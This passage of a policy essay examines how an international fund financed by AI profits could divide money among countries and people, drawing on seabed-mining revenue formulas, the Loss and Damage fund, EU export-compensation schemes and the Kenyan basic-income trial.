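In a July 2026 poll, most Americans favoured making AI companies hand over half of their stock to a fund for Americans (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). That is much more than any of the international proposals would require, so public sympathy for the companies is not preventing a global dividend.

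A survey also asks people to judge a plan on its own. In an election, the plan has to compete with lower taxes, better hospitals and a dividend for the voters themselves, and people who would lose money from it have a strong reason to campaign against it. People can support a policy in a survey without being willing to change their vote for it.

Proposals for an international AI dividend have stated support, but none of the main donor countries has passed a law to share AI profits with people abroad. Paying every adult in the world $30 a month would cost about $2 trillion a year, roughly ten times what those countries gave in official aid in 2024.

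## Deciding which countries and people are paid

If AI companies or governments put $10 billion a year into an international fund, someone would still have to decide how to divide it. A country could gain more from a change in the rule for dividing the money than from a doubling of the fund.

This example uses three invented countries. Country A has about as many people as the Philippines, B has about as many as India, and C has about as many as Malawi. A and B have lost service exports to AI, while C never had any. "Very poor" means living on less than $3 a day.

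| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 110 million | 1,400 million | 20 million |
| Very poor people | 5 million | 75 million | 14 million |
| Lost exports a year | $8 billion | $20 billion | $0 |
| Payment if the fund divides by loss | $2.86 billion | $7.14 billion | $0 |
| Per resident | $26 | $5.10 | $0 |
| Payment if it divides by population | $0.72 billion | $9.15 billion | $0.13 billion |
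| Per resident | $6.54 | $6.54 | $6.54 |
| Payment if it divides by number of very poor | $0.53 billion | $7.98 billion | $1.49 billion |
| Per resident | $4.84 | $5.70 | $74 |

Each rule for dividing the money has a different moral basis. Dividing it in proportion to losses treats it as compensation for harm. Dividing it in proportion to population gives everyone an equal share, which would be justified if knowledge is a common inheritance. Dividing it in proportion to the number of very poor people allocates it according to need.

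B gets at least 71% of the money under every rule because it is so large. A gets more than five times as much under the loss rule as under the need rule. If only the very poor received the money under the need rule, each would get about $106 a year.

The loss rule pays 36 cents for each dollar of lost exports, which may be too much because workers lose only about 18 cents under the earlier assumptions about wages and new jobs. The fund could therefore cover workers' full net loss in A and B for $4.9 billion and distribute the remaining $5.1 billion according to need. A would then receive $1.68 billion, B $7.57 billion and C $0.76 billion.

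The law of the sea already contains a two-step rule of this kind. Before sharing any mining revenue among its members, the International Seabed Authority must pay its own costs and put money into an Economic Assistance Fund. The Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and Other Economic Benefits from Deep-Sea Mining* (2022) explains that the fund is for developing countries whose mineral exports suffer because seabed mining lowers prices or sales. This rule is a close precedent for paying countries whose exports lose out to a new source of supply, but in 2022 the commission meant to define a serious loss did not yet exist.

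### How formulas favour small or large countries

The Authority has also tested formulas for sharing the rest, based on each country's share of population, P, and its income per person, G, relative to the members' average, M. In the simplest version, a country's share is proportional to P × M/G, so a country with half the average income gets twice as much per person as one with average income. Another version takes the square root of that number.

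With the same population and income data, India would receive 27.72% of the money under the simple version and 7.23% under the square root. The International Seabed Authority calculated that the square root spread the money most evenly among member states. It does this by giving less weight to each person in a large country, so the Democratic Republic of the Congo would get about eight times as much per person as India, although Indian incomes are only about four times as high.

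Suppose incomes per person are $4,000 in A, $2,500 in B and $500 in C. The simple formula gives A $0.44 billion, B $8.92 billion and C $0.64 billion. With the square root, A gets $1.49 billion, B $6.72 billion and C $1.80 billion. A fund meant to treat people equally should avoid the square root, but small countries have a good reason to ask for it.

A guaranteed minimum for some countries can override the amounts a formula would give them. The start-up phase of the Loss and Damage fund reserves at least 50% for the least developed countries and small island states, according to Climate Funds Update. If C were the only such country in the example, it would get $5 billion, or $250 per resident. The real group has dozens of members, so the effect on each would be smaller.

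Formulas also give governments a financial interest in their own statistics. If a new survey cut B's count of very poor people from 75 million to 50 million, B would lose about $730 million a year under the need rule, so its government might prefer to delay the survey.

### Governments, displaced workers or all residents

Once a country has its share, the money can go to the government, to the workers who lost their jobs or to everyone.

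| Recipient | Information the fund needs | Main risk | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | National trade and income statistics | Officials spend the money on other things | The government gains by overstating losses |
| Displaced workers | Job records and the cause of each job loss | People whom nobody hired get nothing | Workers may delay taking a new job, and firms may blame AI for ordinary dismissals |
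| All residents | A register of people and a way to pay them | People without documents or phones get nothing | Workers keep the money when they retrain, but officials may inflate the register |

Paying a government takes a single transfer, and the government may already run the schools and unemployment schemes that displaced workers need. But it may spend the money on other things, as when much of the EU's sugar money in Swaziland went to roads. Contributors will want checks, which take time. If a government asks the Loss and Damage fund to pay it directly, outside experts must judge whether its standards match those of the development banks. According to Climate Funds Update, many governments may apply through a development bank or UN agency instead to avoid the delay.

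Payments for losses can also weaken a government's reasons to prepare for them. A country that moved its graduates into other industries in time would lose fewer exports and receive less money. *Study on shock absorbing schemes in ACP countries* (te Velde, Griffith Jones and colleagues, 2011) suggests giving the most vulnerable countries more after a shock, but also giving them money beforehand to become less vulnerable. A claimant country could use the earlier money to pay for retraining while its call centres are still hiring.

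Paying displaced workers is the most direct form of compensation, but poorly designed payments can discourage them from taking new jobs. Suppose a worker who earned $8,800 a year gets 60% of that, or $5,280, while she is out of work. If the best job she can find also pays $5,280, she gains no income by taking it. The fund could instead pay her half the difference between her old and new wages for two years after she starts a new job. This would bring her income to $7,040 a year, and she would still have a reason to look for better work. She would need separate support if she wanted to study full time.

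Deciding who qualifies is harder. Many contact-centre workers leave each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Employers should pay part of the benefit, because otherwise they could help departing staff at no cost to themselves by saying that AI had replaced them. Graduates who never got an offer have no job record to support a claim.

Paying all residents avoids these judgments. Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, add that applying for targeted help takes poor people's time and harms their dignity, and that mistakes exclude some of those who need it most. But universal payments give each person little. Even under the loss rule, A could pay each resident only $26 a year, less than 1% of the $3,500 that the displaced agent loses.

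### The basic-income trial in Kenya

The best evidence on paying everyone comes from a trial that the charity GiveDirectly is running in rural Kenya. Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned 295 villages in two of the country's poorer counties to four groups.

| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term income | 44 | $0.75 a day for 12 years, paid monthly |
| Short-term income | 80 | $0.75 a day for 2 years, paid monthly |
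| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments |
| Control | 100 | Nothing |

About 23,000 adults were eligible for payments, which began in the first half of 2018. The daily amount adds up to $22.50 a month, below Kenya's extreme poverty line, which GiveDirectly's summary, *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study*, puts at about $33 a month.

The researchers surveyed about 8,300 household heads in late 2019 and early 2020, when adults in all three paid groups had received roughly the same amount. The villages with long-term income had 25% more non-farm businesses than the control villages, and net revenue from local businesses was slightly more than 50% higher. People did less paid farm work and more work for themselves, so their total hours did not change. Households consumed about 5% more, mostly food, and depression fell.

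OPB's *It’s one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023) reported that the lump-sum group did best, opening more businesses and earning more from them. But its lead over the long-term group was too small to rule out chance. There is clearer evidence that the lump sum led to more businesses than the short-term income did. Banerjee and colleagues think this is because a shop needs a large sum at the start and poor people find it hard to save or borrow.

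The long-term group also seemed to do better than the short-term group, although both had received the same payments on the same schedule. The statistical evidence for this difference is weaker, but if the difference is real, it must come from the promise of ten more years of income. Long-term recipients were far more likely to join savings clubs, presumably because they could count on having money to contribute. This suggests that a fund would do more good if recipients could rely on it. The lump sum did less for mental health than either monthly income.

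Other research also gives little support to the fear that cash makes people idle. A review of 115 studies of 72 cash programmes in low- and middle-income countries found positive average effects on 10 of 13 outcomes, including the amount that people worked, according to its abstract, which is quoted in Knight (2026), *U.S. National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) publishes meta-analisis*.

Paying everyone in a poor area is also practical on a larger scale. *The World's Largest Unconditional Cash Transfer Is Building an Economy* (Knight, 2026) describes a $198 million GiveDirectly programme that is paying up to 230,000 adults in two districts of Malawi about $700 each. If all 230,000 are paid, roughly four-fifths of the budget will reach people as cash. The Malawian farmer could be one of them, whether or not AI has affected his work.

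We can learn much less from the Kenyan results about the Filipino agent. The villages had no more than 100 households each, and 73% of households ran a farm. A new shop in such a village may have few competitors. If thousands of agents in Manila lost their jobs at once and opened shops, they would compete for customers who also had less to spend. The payments, about $270 a year, were also tiny compared with the wages a call-centre worker stands to lose.

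The trial also cannot show what a permanent worldwide payment would do. Outside donors supplied the money, so nobody in Kenya paid higher taxes to fund it. People who moved into the villages later were not eligible, which removed one reason to move there. The researchers found no clear change in prices at nearby markets, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. The published results cover only the first two years, and even the long-term income ends after 12 years. GiveDirectly notes that most long-term evidence on cash comes from programmes that attach conditions. Two of the five researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, though the design of the trial limits how much this could affect the results.

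At the Kenyan rate of $270 a year, the $10 billion fund could pay 37 million adults, while countries A, B and C together have 94 million very poor people.

### A payment triggered by missing exports

Under the insurance rule modelled on Stabex, a fund that compensates for losses pays nothing to a country whose exports are still growing, but more slowly than before.

The EU's later scheme, FLEX, also covered only goods, so lost call-centre contracts would not have counted. Under rules from the ACP-EC Council of Ministers (2008), a country normally qualified if its exports fell at least 10% below the average of the previous four years, leaving out the most extreme year. A fall of 2% was enough for the least developed, landlocked and island countries, among others. The loss also had to be at least 0.5% of GDP, and a country could receive money for at most three years in a row. The payment was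 the loss multiplied by the share of GDP that the government collected as revenue, with that share capped at 25%. A country that lost $100 million of exports and collected 18% of GDP as revenue would get $18 million.

A fund could compare service exports with a forecast instead. te Velde and colleagues favoured forecasts for a different reason: final trade statistics arrive too late to help in a crisis. They proposed a trigger based on a 3% shock to GDP, which in 2009 would have covered about half of the countries they studied. They warned that different triggers can lead to very different payments.

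Suppose an independent panel forecasts a country's service exports for three years and does not revise the forecast. If exports are more than 5% below the forecast, the fund replaces the taxes lost on the part of the shortfall beyond 5%. Under the earlier assumptions, taxes equal 6.6% of exports. The table applies this rule to the imaginary country that started with 1,000,000 outsourcing workers, assuming its exports were forecast to grow 6% a year but grow only 2%.

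| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast exports | $21.3 billion | $22.6 billion | $23.9 billion |
| Trigger, 5% below forecast | $20.2 billion | $21.5 billion | $22.7 billion |
| Actual exports | $20.5 billion | $20.9 billion | $21.3 billion |
| Shortfall below the trigger | $0 | $0.54 billion | $1.41 billion |
| Payment | $0 | $36 million | $93 million |

The country receives money even though its exports reach a new record every year. If the panel made a new forecast each year from the latest figures, exports would be only 3.8% below the forecast every time, and the fund would never pay. If the fixed forecast assumed growth of 4% instead of 6%, the country would get nothing for two years and about $10 million in the third.

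Paying only for the shortfall beyond the trigger also gives governments less reason to underreport exports. A rule like FLEX's pays a country for its whole shortfall once it crosses the trigger. In year 2, a government with exports just above the trigger could gain about $75 million by reporting slightly less. Under the rule in the table, hiding $50 million of exports would gain it at most $3.3 million.

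Like the Stabex rule, this trigger can release money for losses that AI did not cause. If clients moved $3 billion of work from country A to country B, A might qualify for payment while B kept the new business. The fund could prevent this by paying only when the combined exports of all claimant countries also fell short. But A would then get nothing if its call centres closed because of AI while B's software exports grew enough to offset the loss.

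Exchange rates can also hide a loss. FLEX measured exports in local currency, adjusted for inflation. If a country's exports fell 8% in dollars while its currency lost 10% of its value against the dollar, those exports would rise about 2% in local currency before adjusting for inflation. A country that needs dollars to pay for imports should therefore want the fund to measure exports in dollars.

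The most serious failure occurs when jobs disappear while revenue grows. Suppose the outsourcing centres in the imaginary country buy AI themselves. Their exports meet the year 2 forecast of $22.6 billion, but employment falls from 1,020,000 to 900,000. The fund pays nothing, although the missing jobs paid about $1.06 billion a year in wages.

A second trigger based on the industry's total payroll would catch this loss. But the case for international money is weaker, because the centres that save on wages are in the country and its government can tax their extra profit. It is stronger if that profit goes to foreign owners or AI suppliers.

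### Votes, audits and withdrawals

A does best if the fund divides the money by loss, B if it divides it by population, and C if it divides it by need. If each country had one vote, population would beat either alternative by two votes to one, because A prefers it to need and C prefers it to loss. If votes were proportional to population, B could choose the rule alone. The countries that pay into the fund would also want votes.

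The Loss and Damage fund's board has 14 members from developing countries and 12 from developed ones. If they can't reach consensus, a decision needs four-fifths of the members present and voting, so any six can block it when all 26 vote. This protects contributors and minorities on the board, but it would be a poor way to approve urgent payments. An AI fund could write its payment formula into the founding agreement and require a large majority only to change it. The fund would then calculate payments from published figures, without a vote.

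The figures used to set payments need an audit. FLEX could advance a government up to 100% of its expected payment based on provisional statistics, then correct the amount when the final ones arrived. An AI fund could do the same. If it advanced $93 million and the government turned out to be owed only $60 million, it could deduct $33 million from later payments. FLEX also required governments to show the money in their public accounts, so local journalists and unions could track it.

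Audits cannot protect a fund from losing a contributor. The United States gave up its seat on the Loss and Damage fund's board in March 2025, and Australia took its place. Other governments have been slow to pay what they pledged. Contributors can also leave quietly by declining to give more when the fund asks for new money, which Schalatek notes is supposed to happen only every four years.

If a payer that supplied 40% of the $10 billion withdrew, the AI fund would be short $4 billion a year. A reserve equal to one year's payments would cover the gap for two and a half years. The founding agreement could also require two years' notice, although a departing government might ignore it. Shares in AI companies would be safer than annual contributions, because a payer could not take them back after handing them over.

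The agreement should also specify in advance which countries bear the cut. FLEX reduced every country's payment by the same proportion when claims exceeded its budget. If the AI fund likewise divided its remaining $6 billion in proportion to need, C's payment would fall from $1.49 billion to $0.89 billion. Protecting C's full payment would leave A with $0.28 billion and B with $4.23 billion, and both would probably object.
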